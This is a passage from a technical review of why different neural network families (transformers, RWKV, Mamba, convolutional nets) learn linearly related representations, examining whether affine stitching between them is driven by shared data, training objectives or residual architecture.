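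The geometry is also robust. When Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia statistics, 1,000-dimensional embeddings still arranged the months in a circle. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also depend on the time of year, so how often each month appears with them still indicates its place in the circle. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) gives a related explanation for the analogy in which king − man + woman is close to queen. The analogy appears if words have yes-or-no attributes that affect co-occurrence, and it persists even when the word pairs themselves are removed from the corpus.

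Karkada and colleagues argue that such principles don't depend on architecture. But their proofs cover only word embeddings, where a word has the same vector in every sentence. In a language model, "May" can be a month or a verb, and the circle of months becomes more regular in later layers when the context makes the meaning clear. Co-occurrence statistics don't explain that change, and different architecture families might diverge in the layers that cause it.

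### From concepts to next-token prediction

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, explain linear representations through both the data and the training objective. In their simplified model of language, each token corresponds to a set of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal or male. A context determines some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal, but not whether it is male.

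Suppose the model has learned that, whenever gender is open, the odds of male to female are the same regardless of the other concepts. Then for every such context x,

(g(king) − g(queen)) · f(x) = log(odds of male to female) = (g(man) − g(woman)) · f(x)

The two difference vectors have the same product with every f(x) of this kind, so their projections onto the space that these f(x) span must be identical. Gender therefore corresponds to a single direction in that space.

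Real concepts aren't independent in this way, so Jiang and colleagues add an argument about training. If a context settles the gender, a word of the wrong gender should have a probability of 0. The model can approach 0 only by making the difference in scores ever larger. They prove, for a simplified loss with the context vectors held fixed, that gradient descent turns the difference vectors for all word pairs towards the same direction. In their simulations, linear concepts emerged even when the concepts depended on each other in random ways.

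If A's activation is a sum of concept directions u₁, u₂, …, and B's is the same sum with directions v₁, v₂, …, a matrix that sends each u to the corresponding v converts A's activation into B's. Such a matrix always exists if the u directions are linearly independent. They can't be when there are more concepts than dimensions, as with the features of Pythia and Mamba, so the matrix then also requires the two models to arrange their concepts in similar ways. Jiang and colleagues give some reason to expect this, since they find that gradient descent can make the directions of independent concepts nearly perpendicular.

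### The same pattern without the same linear features

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied how transformers, linear recurrent networks, LSTMs and word embeddings represent numbers. All of them learned features that repeat with periods of 2, 5 and 10, as one would expect from a shared pattern in the data. But only some of the models' representations let a linear classifier recover a number's remainder after division by the period, such as whether the number is odd or even.

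This difference limits what a stitch can do. If an affine map converted A's vectors exactly into B's, applying the map and then any linear classifier for B would give a linear classifier for A. So if remainders are linearly readable in B but not in A, no affine map can convert A's vectors exactly into B's, even though both networks have features with the same periods.

Fu and colleagues found that models can acquire the linearly readable version in two ways. They can learn it from ordinary text, where numbers occur together with words and with other numbers, or from addition problems whose numbers span several tokens. Addition problems with single-token numbers don't have this effect. Shared data can therefore produce a similar pattern in very different networks, but whether the pattern is linearly readable depends on the details of training.

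### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a much broader version of the data explanation, in which networks with different data, objectives and even kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The researchers compared 78 vision models in pairs, counting how many of each image's nearest neighbours the two models shared. Models that could do more tasks agreed more with each other, and better language models agreed more with vision models. One proposed cause is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Another is that larger networks are more likely to be able to learn the best representation.

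The main challenge came from *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). Similarity scores can be high by chance in wide networks, and picking the best match among many pairs of layers inflates them further in deep ones. Correcting for both effects removed most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry, but the agreement between nearest neighbours remained. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes that only local neighbourhoods converge. It finds agreement in the larger structure too, though this weakens as the test requires distances to match more exactly. An affine stitch doesn't need distances to match, so this debate doesn't settle whether stitching should work.

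### Why residual addition favours linear reading

The last explanation concerns the design that many modern networks share. With residual connections, the final activation is a sum:

h_final = h_0 + block_1(h_0) + block_2(h_1) + …

where h_0 is the input to the first block and h_k is the running total after block k. Ignoring normalisation, the output layer multiplies this sum by a matrix C, so the scores are also a sum, C h_0 + C block_1(h_0) and so on. Every block can affect the output directly by adding a vector that C already reads in the right way.

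Blocks can communicate with each other in the same way. If block 3 adds a vector to the running total, that vector stays there unless a later block cancels it. Later blocks usually begin by multiplying the total by a matrix, which can easily pick out that vector's direction. All later blocks can therefore easily read a feature stored along a fixed direction, whereas each would have to decode a more complicated format separately.

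This persistence also helps to explain why differently numbered layers of RWKV and Pythia matched almost as well as same-numbered ones.

Two networks that both use residual addition can still use different coordinates for their hidden states. Without normalisation, one could multiply everything a network's blocks add by an invertible matrix Q, and multiply everything they read by Q⁻¹. The network would give the same outputs, but its hidden state would be Qh instead of h. An affine stitch can undo this change of coordinates, but it can't undo a difference in what the networks store, such as when one keeps a number and the other keeps only its absolute value.

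Two networks' final features can be linearly related even if only one of the networks uses residual connections. Inception-v1 concatenates the outputs of parallel convolutions and never adds them to their input. When McNeely-White and colleagues used a linear map to feed its final features into a ResNet's classifier, accuracy fell by only a few points.

Final features are a weak test of this explanation, however. Both networks end in a linear layer, so training has to make the classes linearly separable by that point, regardless of how the earlier layers work. The middle layers would be a better test, but stitching from VGG networks, which have no residual connections, into ResNets gave mixed results there. The language models can't be used to settle the question either, because Pythia, RWKV and Mamba all have residual connections. Fu and colleagues' result for word embeddings is more informative,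 because these models have no stack of layers but still learned the same periods as the transformers.

### What depth can reveal

If the objective were the whole explanation, linear maps should work best at the final features, and nothing would guarantee that they work earlier. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, extend the theory to middle layers, but only under a strict condition. Suppose that the outputs of a trained network are fully determined, and that the layers after the cut change distances between nearby points by a factor of at most 1 + L in either direction. Two trainings of the network then have activations at the cut that match up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error of at most

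ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ

where c and Δ don't depend on the network. If L is 0.01, the square root is already 0.14, and if L is 1, it is 1.73. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to test. It also seems unlikely to hold closely in an image classifier, whose later layers pull pictures of the same class together. And the theorem compares repeated trainings of one kind of model, so it doesn't directly cover pairs from different families.

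Gorbett and Jana report the clearest evidence that the effect is limited to the end of the network. They fitted affine maps from the final hidden states of one transformer to those of another, separately trained one, then used the second model's output layer to generate text. To test the effect of depth, they fitted maps between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on 1.55 million pairs of token vectors from 4,000 exam questions. The table gives the percentage of 100 other questions that the joined model answered correctly.

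| Depth of the mapped layers | Qwen to Llama | Llama to Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| About a quarter | 0 | 0 |
| About half | 0 | 0 |
| About three quarters | 0 | 0 |
| One block before the end | 67 | 0 |
| After the last block | 70 | 58 |

Gorbett and Jana conclude that linear compatibility is a property of the output space and isn't evidence of shared reasoning, but their test probably can't support this conclusion for the middle layers. They evaluated every map by sending its result straight to the second model's output layer, apparently without running the blocks in between. Llama's output layer was trained on vectors from Llama's last block, so even a perfect copy of Llama's halfway activations might produce nonsense. The experiment needed a control that sent the real halfway activations to the output layer. When Kotama and colleagues did this with Pythia, predictions from the activations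 after five of its 32 blocks were barely above chance.

Gorbett and Jana also write that the maps fitted the training pairs to machine precision at every depth. This probably describes how accurately the computer solved the regression equations. It can hardly be the prediction error, because a matrix with about 15 million entries can't reproduce more than five billion target numbers exactly unless the two models are perfectly linearly related. The zeros in the table therefore don't show how well the middle layers match.

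The results at the final layer are more informative, and they are consistent with the argument from the objective. In 23 pairs of larger models, the quality of the generated text correlated strongly (0.90) with how often the two tokenizers produced the same tokens. The theorem applies only when both models have the same outputs, so stitching should work less well when their vocabularies differ. But different vocabularies would also make it harder to pair token vectors for the fit, so the correlation has more than one possible cause.

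Mapping Llama-3.2-1B into Llama-3-8B gave poor text, with an average rating of 1.8 out of 10, even though the two models share a tokenizer. The smaller model's probabilities are presumably less accurate, and the theorem doesn't apply to models whose probabilities differ.

Most of the relation between models also carried over to a new task and a different kind of text. Gorbett and Jana used Wikipedia articles and film reviews to fit maps between five text-embedding models, then used the maps to sort news stories into four topics. Accuracy was 71% to 86% in the three pairs they report, compared with 92% to 93% for classifiers trained on all the labelled stories and 25% for guessing.

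Middle layers can still be compatible enough for a stitch. In experiments that ran the second model's remaining blocks, the stitch from Pythia into RWKV and Chen and colleagues' stitches between transformers both worked at middle layers.

The match still seems to be looser in the middle than at either end. In Gabriel and colleagues' comparison of Mamba with four transformers, rotations matched texts correctly far less often in the middle half of the networks than at the embedding or final layer. The objective and the data together could explain this dip, though we couldn't predict it from either one alone. All the models start from the same words, with the same statistics, and end by predicting the same kind of output. In between, each network can combine the words in more ways, but residual connections may carry through enough information about the original words for a stitch to keep working.

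## How much do shared training data and objectives explain?

Networks can be linearly related without having been trained on the same examples, at least at their final features. Their training objectives seem to matter more, because an objective can lead a network to store information in a form that a matrix can't easily use. But most of the evidence for both points comes from networks of the same family. Nearly all the cross-family pairs in the earlier sections share training data, an objective or both.

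### Three things called "data"

The idea that a shared geometry comes from "the data" could refer to any of three things:

- **The training corpus** is the particular collection of pictures or texts that a network learned from, such as ImageNet or the Pile.
- **The fitting inputs** are the pictures or texts that an experimenter runs through two trained networks to fit the stitch.
- **The underlying regularities** are patterns in the world or in language that any large sample would reveal. For example, cars tend to appear on roads, and "ski" tends to appear near the names of winter months.

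A corpus contains both general regularities and accidental ones that come from how people assembled it. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include more than a hundred dog breeds, so every network that learns to classify them has to devote some features to telling terriers apart, even though representing the visual world in general doesn't require this.

Two networks trained on the same corpus may have matching activations because of accidents of that corpus, so a shared corpus confounds the claim that networks discover a general geometry. But if the geometry comes from regularities in the data, removing everything that two corpora have in common is a poor test, because it also removes the proposed cause. For example, the data explanation predicts that a stitch would fail between a network trained only on pictures of galaxies and one trained only on pictures of shoes. A better test changes the examples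 but keeps the regularities, for instance by training each network on a different half of the same collection.

The inputs used to fit a stitch are a separate problem, because the stitch learns to convert only the kinds of variation they contain. These inputs can also overlap with the models' training data, as ImageNet did for most of Moayeri and colleagues' models and Alpaca did when Kotama and colleagues stitched RWKV to Pythia.

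Similarity scores also depend on the inputs used. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2024) calculated linear CKA for every pair among 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. Pairs that were relatively similar on one dataset tended to be relatively similar on another, with an average correlation of 0.76 between datasets. However, scores on aircraft photographs and medical images correlated poorly with those on almost every other dataset. A stitch fitted and tested on one kind of image may therefore give a misleading idea of how well two networks match in general.

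### What the cross-family pairs share

The table lists the main cross-family pairs from the earlier sections whose networks stayed frozen.

| Pair | Training corpus | Objective | Classes or tokenizer | Vector length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNets and supervised vision transformers | ImageNet | Classification | Same 1,000 classes | Varies |
| ResNet-18 and Swin-Ti, early layers | ImageNet | Classification | Same 1,000 classes | 128 and 192 |
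| OpenAI's CLIP ResNets and CLIP transformers | Same captioned pictures | Matching pictures to captions | No fixed classes | Varies |
| ResNet-18 and the transformer CLIP ViT-B/16 | Different | Different | Classes and captions | 512 in both |
| RWKV-7B and Pythia-6.9B | The Pile, then overlapping instruction data | Next token | Same tokenizer | 4,096 in both |
| Mamba and Pythia of similar size | The Pile | Next token | Same tokenizer | Same |
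| Mamba-1.4B and Qwen2.5, SmolLM2 or OLMo | Different | Next token | Mostly different | 2,048, or 1,536 for Qwen2.5 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | Different | Next token | Different | 4,096 in both |

The Pile appears so often because it was the standard open corpus when these models were released. *Revenge of the Fallen?* (Michaelov, Arnett and Bergen, 2024) confirms that the Pythia, RWKV-4 and original Mamba models were all trained on it.

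Among the language models, only the pair RWKV and Pythia has passed the hardest test, in which the back model continues computing from converted activations. These two models share everything in the table. Pairs with different corpora have passed only easier tests, such as finding the right text among 32 or transferring a single concept. The best linear map Gabriel and colleagues found was between Mamba and SmolLM2, even though Mamba shares its corpus with Pythia and not with SmolLM2, so a good map at the final layer evidently doesn't require a common corpus.

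Among the image models, ResNet-18 and CLIP differ in architecture family, training data and objective. The map from ResNet-18 into CLIP still fitted well, though only on images from ten very different classes.

The training corpora of different large models usually overlap. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) describes completely independent training data as unattainable today, because models such as Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo all draw on web crawls, GitHub, books and Wikipedia. The paper's untrained networks had almost no similarity to each other, which rules out architecture as the only cause. But this control doesn't distinguish the effect of shared documents from the effect of shared regularities, because an untrained network has learned neither.

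### Networks trained on different faces

Face recognition provides a cleaner test, because developers have trained networks for the same task on different collections of people. During training, the network usually learns to classify photographs by person. Developers then discard the classifier and use the cosine between two photographs' final features to decide whether they show the same person. Without a classifier, the empty stitch C_B⁺C_A can't arise. Linear identifiability gives no guarantee either, because networks trained on different people had different possible outputs.

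McNeely-White and colleagues tested four convolutional face networks that each produce 512 numbers per face. Two were Inception-ResNets trained with the same loss function, one on images of 10,575 people from CASIA-WebFace and the other on images of 9,131 people from VGGFace2. The other two, a MobileNet and a ResNet-50, were trained with a different loss function on MS-Celeb-1M, which contains images of 100,000 people.

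For each ordered pair of networks, A and B, the researchers used ridge regression to fit a linear map on 2,700 pairs of photographs. Both photographs in a pair showed the same person, and one went through network A and the other through network B. The researchers then tested the map on new pairs, half of which showed two different people. The maps raised accuracy from close to 50%, the level expected from guessing, to between 98.1% and 99.0%. The networks alone reached 98.7% to 99.5%. No map lost more than 1.0% of the front model's accuracy.

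The 12 maps can be grouped by what the two networks had in common:

| What differs between the networks | Number of maps | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Training set only | 2 | 0.35% |
| Architecture only | 2 | 0.64% |
| Training set, architecture and loss function | 8 | 0.65% |

The two networks trained on the same faces with the same loss function did no better than pairs of networks that shared neither. If quirks of the training set produced the match, that pair should have done better. But the differences are tiny, since 0.3% of the 6,000 test pairs is only 18, and the networks' own accuracy varied by about half a percentage point between parts of the test.

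The test was also nearly too easy to reveal any loss. McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2021), in *Canonical Face Embeddings*, therefore used a harder set of photographs and video frames, with ten convolutional networks. These had learned from five training sets, ranging from half a million to 17 million images. The researchers set each network's threshold so that it wrongly accepted 1% of the pairs showing different people, and measured what share of the true matches it accepted:

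| Comparison | Average share of true matches accepted |
|---|---|
| Each network with itself | 0.96 |
| Two networks, linear map | 0.95 |
| Two networks, rotation only | 0.91 |

Some people seem to appear in both the fitting and test photographs, so a map might have learned where those particular people belong, but that can't explain most of the result. Many of the rotations worked almost as well when the researchers fitted them on only 256 images, which can include only a small fraction of the roughly 3,500 people in the test.

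McNeely-White and colleagues' experiment shows that networks can match even when they have different architectures and were trained on different pictures of different people. The paper concludes that the match depends mainly on the task, and perhaps on nothing else. But all ten networks had the same task, so the experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion. The task and the regularities of human faces both remain possible causes.

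Two of the ten networks suggest that details of the objective do matter. Both were ResNet-100s trained on the same 17 million images, but one used a shortcut that calculated the loss over a random tenth of the people at each training step. That network was noticeably harder to map into several of the others, even though the two performed almost equally well on their own, accepting 0.988 and 0.987 of the true matches.

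### Vision models with different data and objectives

Unlike the face networks, which shared a task, the vision transformers stitched together in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* differ in training data and objective but belong to the same architecture family. The main pair is DINOv2, trained on 142 million images without any text, and SigLIP 2, trained on captioned images. Each has 24 blocks. The main test was classifying satellite images, which neither model was built for.

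The researchers found that the two models could be hard or easy to join depending on how they fitted the stitch. Besides direct matching and task-loss fitting, they tried matching the final features. This method minimises

Σ_i ‖back(stitch(h_A,i)) − back(h_B,i)‖²

where back(h) is the back model's final output for the activation h. Like direct matching, it needs no labels. But it weighs each error by its effect on the end of the network, where small mismatches from an early cut can have grown large.

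The table shows accuracy when a small nonlinear network stitches DINOv2 into SigLIP 2. For every row, the researchers finished by fitting the stitch to the task loss.

| First stage of fitting | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 14 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1 | 39.4 | 62.3 | 68.6 |
| Direct matching | 33.1 | 57.8 | 67.3 | 70.3 |
| Matching the final features | 51.7 | 59.8 | 68.0 | 71.8 |

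Linear classifiers on the unmodified models scored 46.7% for DINOv2 and 53.5% for SigLIP 2. A better fitting method doubled the stitched model's score, so the models' different training histories did not cause the low score under task-loss fitting. A researcher who used only task-loss fitting would have wrongly concluded that the early layers were incompatible.

With the better fitting method, an affine stitch came within about six points of the nonlinear stitch at 11 of the 12 combinations of layer and direction. The exception was layer 2 from DINOv2 into SigLIP 2, where the affine stitch scored 26.1% and the nonlinear stitch scored 51.7%.

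The joined models also beat a control in which the researchers inserted the same kind of stitch into a single model. At layer 14, the two joins scored 68.0% and 69.6%, while the controls scored 59.7% and 62.0%. The researchers take this as a sign that stitching combines the strengths of both models. However, the controls at layer 6 scored 41.5% for DINOv2 and 50.5% for SigLIP 2, which is worse than linear classifiers on the unmodified models. A stitch that left the activations unchanged should have matched those classifiers, so something must have gone wrong in fitting the controls, and beating them is weaker evidence than it appears.

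These scores all involve labels, so class clusters could explain part of the success. The researchers also fitted stitches at layer 22 without labels, by matching the final features on 1.1 million general pictures, and then trained a linear classifier on the joined model's output. The table compares these stitches with ones fitted on pictures from the test task.

| Task and direction | Fitted on task pictures | Fitted on general pictures |
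|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, DINOv2 into SigLIP 2 | 54.7 | 53.8 |
| Satellite images, SigLIP 2 into DINOv2 | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| Animal species, DINOv2 into SigLIP 2 | 77.3 | 77.5 |
| Animal species, SigLIP 2 into DINOv2 | 75.5 | 77.7 |

Changing the images used to fit the stitch made little difference, so the stitch had not just learned the quirks of one set. But the cut is close to the end of the network, and this test seems to have used the nonlinear stitch.

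The experiments did not include a pair of transformers trained on the same corpus with the same objective. The results therefore show that models can be compatible without sharing either, but not how much these differences reduce compatibility. A weak front model does hurt performance, since the joined model did worse than the stronger back model's own control when CLIP, the weakest model tested, came first. Stitching worked well with CLIP as the back model.

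### Objective against architecture

Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *Objectives Matter*, kept the corpus constant and varied the objective. They compared vision transformers of identical design, all trained on ImageNet without labels. MoCo v3 and DINO learn to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same picture, while MAE learns to predict the pixels in missing parts of a picture.

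MoCo v3 and DINO had similar activations by CKA, but MAE's were very different from both. Shekhar and colleagues also found that a transformer and a convolutional network that both learned from altered copies of images were consistently more similar than two transformers with different kinds of objective. When the transformer and convolutional network both learned by filling in pixels, they were more similar than two transformers with different objectives only if the layers compared were at different depths. At similar depths, the two pairs were about equally similar.

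CKA is an imperfect guide to affine stitching, but the same paper also reports how well a linear classifier can recognise ImageNet classes from each transformer's final class token:

| Objective | Linear classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| DINO | 77.8% |
| MoCo v3 | 76.3% |
| MAE | 67.7% |

These accuracies are also upper limits for a stitched network, so an affine stitch from MAE's class token into another ImageNet classifier should reach at most about 68%. That is ten points below the limit for DINO, which has the same architecture and training images. By comparison, changing the architecture but not the objective or the labels lowered the accuracy of the ten convolutional ImageNet networks by a median of only 1.9%.

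MAE retains some of the missing information that another network would need, but not in a form that is linearly readable at the final layer. A three-layer nonlinear classifier gained 1.3 points, and a linear classifier that also used the earlier layers gained 2.4. A stitch at an earlier layer might therefore lose less.

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, looked at how the choice of measure affects such comparisons. They compared the final features of 35 models trained on ImageNet's 1,000-class version. The models fell into six groups: convolutional networks and transformers, each trained with or without labels, plus two hybrid designs, ConvNeXt and Swin. For each similarity measure, they calculated how clearly the groups stood apart:

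d′ = (average similarity within groups − average similarity between groups) / typical spread of the scores

With averages of 0.8 and 0.6 and a spread of 0.1, for example, d′ would be 2.

| Measure | What it allows | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Representational similarity analysis | Compares distances between pictures, with no fitting | 3.95 |
| Soft matching | Pairs up single features | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | Fits a rotation or reflection | 2.96 |
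| Linear predictivity | Fits any matrix | 2.09 |
| SVCCA | Fits a matrix on each side and counts the resulting directions equally | 1.02 |

The groups become harder to tell apart as the fitted map becomes more flexible. A matrix can therefore undo many of the differences between them, which is encouraging for affine stitching. Some differences remain, since the d′ for linear predictivity is still 2.09. Wu and colleagues also leave open whether the flexible measures detect something the networks really share or are just less sensitive.

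A score combining all the measures grouped ResNets trained without labels with transformers trained without labels, rather than with ResNets trained with labels. The MAE models were an exception and grouped with ConvNeXt and Swin. So the objective often mattered more than the architecture, but this result depends on the stricter measures, since linear predictivity alone produced only vague groups.

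Ciernik and colleagues also found that the objective mattered most, but they measured how consistent the similarities between models were from one set of pictures to the next. Similarities were most consistent among models trained without labels, and least consistent between models trained on captions and models trained on labels. Consistency did not differ significantly between convolutional networks and transformers, although it was slightly lower for comparisons across the two families. The researchers warn that the objective and the corpus overlap in their sample. None of the 14 models trained on captions learned from ImageNet, and only those models used the largest corpora, so part of the effect could come from the data.

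The same problem affects language models. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found higher CKA among three models that predict the next token than between any of them and FLAN-T5's transformer encoder, which reads text in both directions. The paper notes that design and objective vary with the type of training data, so it can't separate their effects.

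Under linear measures, the training objective is the best candidate for the most important factor, mainly because of the MAE results. Those results give a limit on what a stitch could achieve, but they don't come from an actual stitch. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the loss from affine maps is due to the objective and how much to the architecture.

### When the regularities differ

The face networks learned from different examples of the same kind of data. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) used English text to compare language models whose training data differed much more. Some were trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories in English, and others on computer code.

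At the first block, two story models with different starting weights were only slightly more similar to each other than to the code models, with a CKA gap of 0.06. From the fifth block on, the gap was 0.39. The story models spread their activations over about 26 effective dimensions, while models trained on binary data used only two or three. An affine map from a binary-data model into a story model would have to reconstruct most of the story model's variation from directions in which the binary-data model's activations hardly vary.

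Together with the face experiments, this suggests that shared regularities matter much more than shared examples. The comparison is loose, because one result uses affine maps on convolutional networks and the other uses CKA on language models. The test also puts the code models at a disadvantage, since they had seen little English. The story models might look just as poor on a test with code.

### The missing experiment

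To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary architecture, corpus and objective independently. Images would suit this well, because all three families have vision versions. A possible design would train:

- **Three architectures:** a convolutional network, a vision transformer and a vision version of Mamba, with similar size and accuracy.
- **Three training sets:** two sets of animal photographs with the same classes but no pictures in common, and a third set that shows only manufactured objects.
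- **Two objectives:** classification, and learning without labels from altered copies.

Training each combination from two sets of starting weights would give 36 networks. The researchers would fit affine stitches by direct matching, in both directions, at a middle layer and at the final features. The images used for fitting should come from a separate collection not used to train any of the networks, and untrained networks would serve as a control.

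The table uses invented numbers to show what R² might look like under four simple explanations. Each row starts from two networks that differ only in their starting weights, then changes one factor.

| What else differs | Accidents of the corpus matter | Regularities matter | Objective matters | Architecture matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The pictures, but not the classes | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
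| Animals or objects | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| The objective | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| The architecture | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.45 |

The second row is the most useful for testing the confound. If R² falls when the networks are trained on different pictures of the same animals, the match depends on the specific images. If it falls only when one network is trained on animals and the other on objects, the match depends on what the pictures show. The networks trained without labels would show whether changing the pictures matters even when training does not use the classes.

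Real results would probably be a mixture, which is why the factors have to be crossed and not just changed one at a time. Suppose that a different architecture lowers R² from 0.80 to 0.75, and so does a different set of pictures. Changing both could have quite different effects (these numbers are invented too):

| | Same pictures | Different pictures, if the effects add up | Different pictures, if sharing pictures had made up for the architecture |
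|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Different architecture | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

In the last column, two families match well only if they were trained on the same images. Experiments that change one factor at a time would miss this dependence. The stitches between RWKV and Pythia can't rule out a similar dependence in language models, because both models were trained on the Pile.

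A language version could start from existing models. Mamba-130M, Pythia-160M and RWKV-4 169M were all trained on the Pile with the same objective. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) also introduces new Pythia, Mamba and RWKV models, trained from several random seeds per architecture, and compares their predictions over the course of training. Either set would need counterparts trained on a second corpus that shares no documents with the first.
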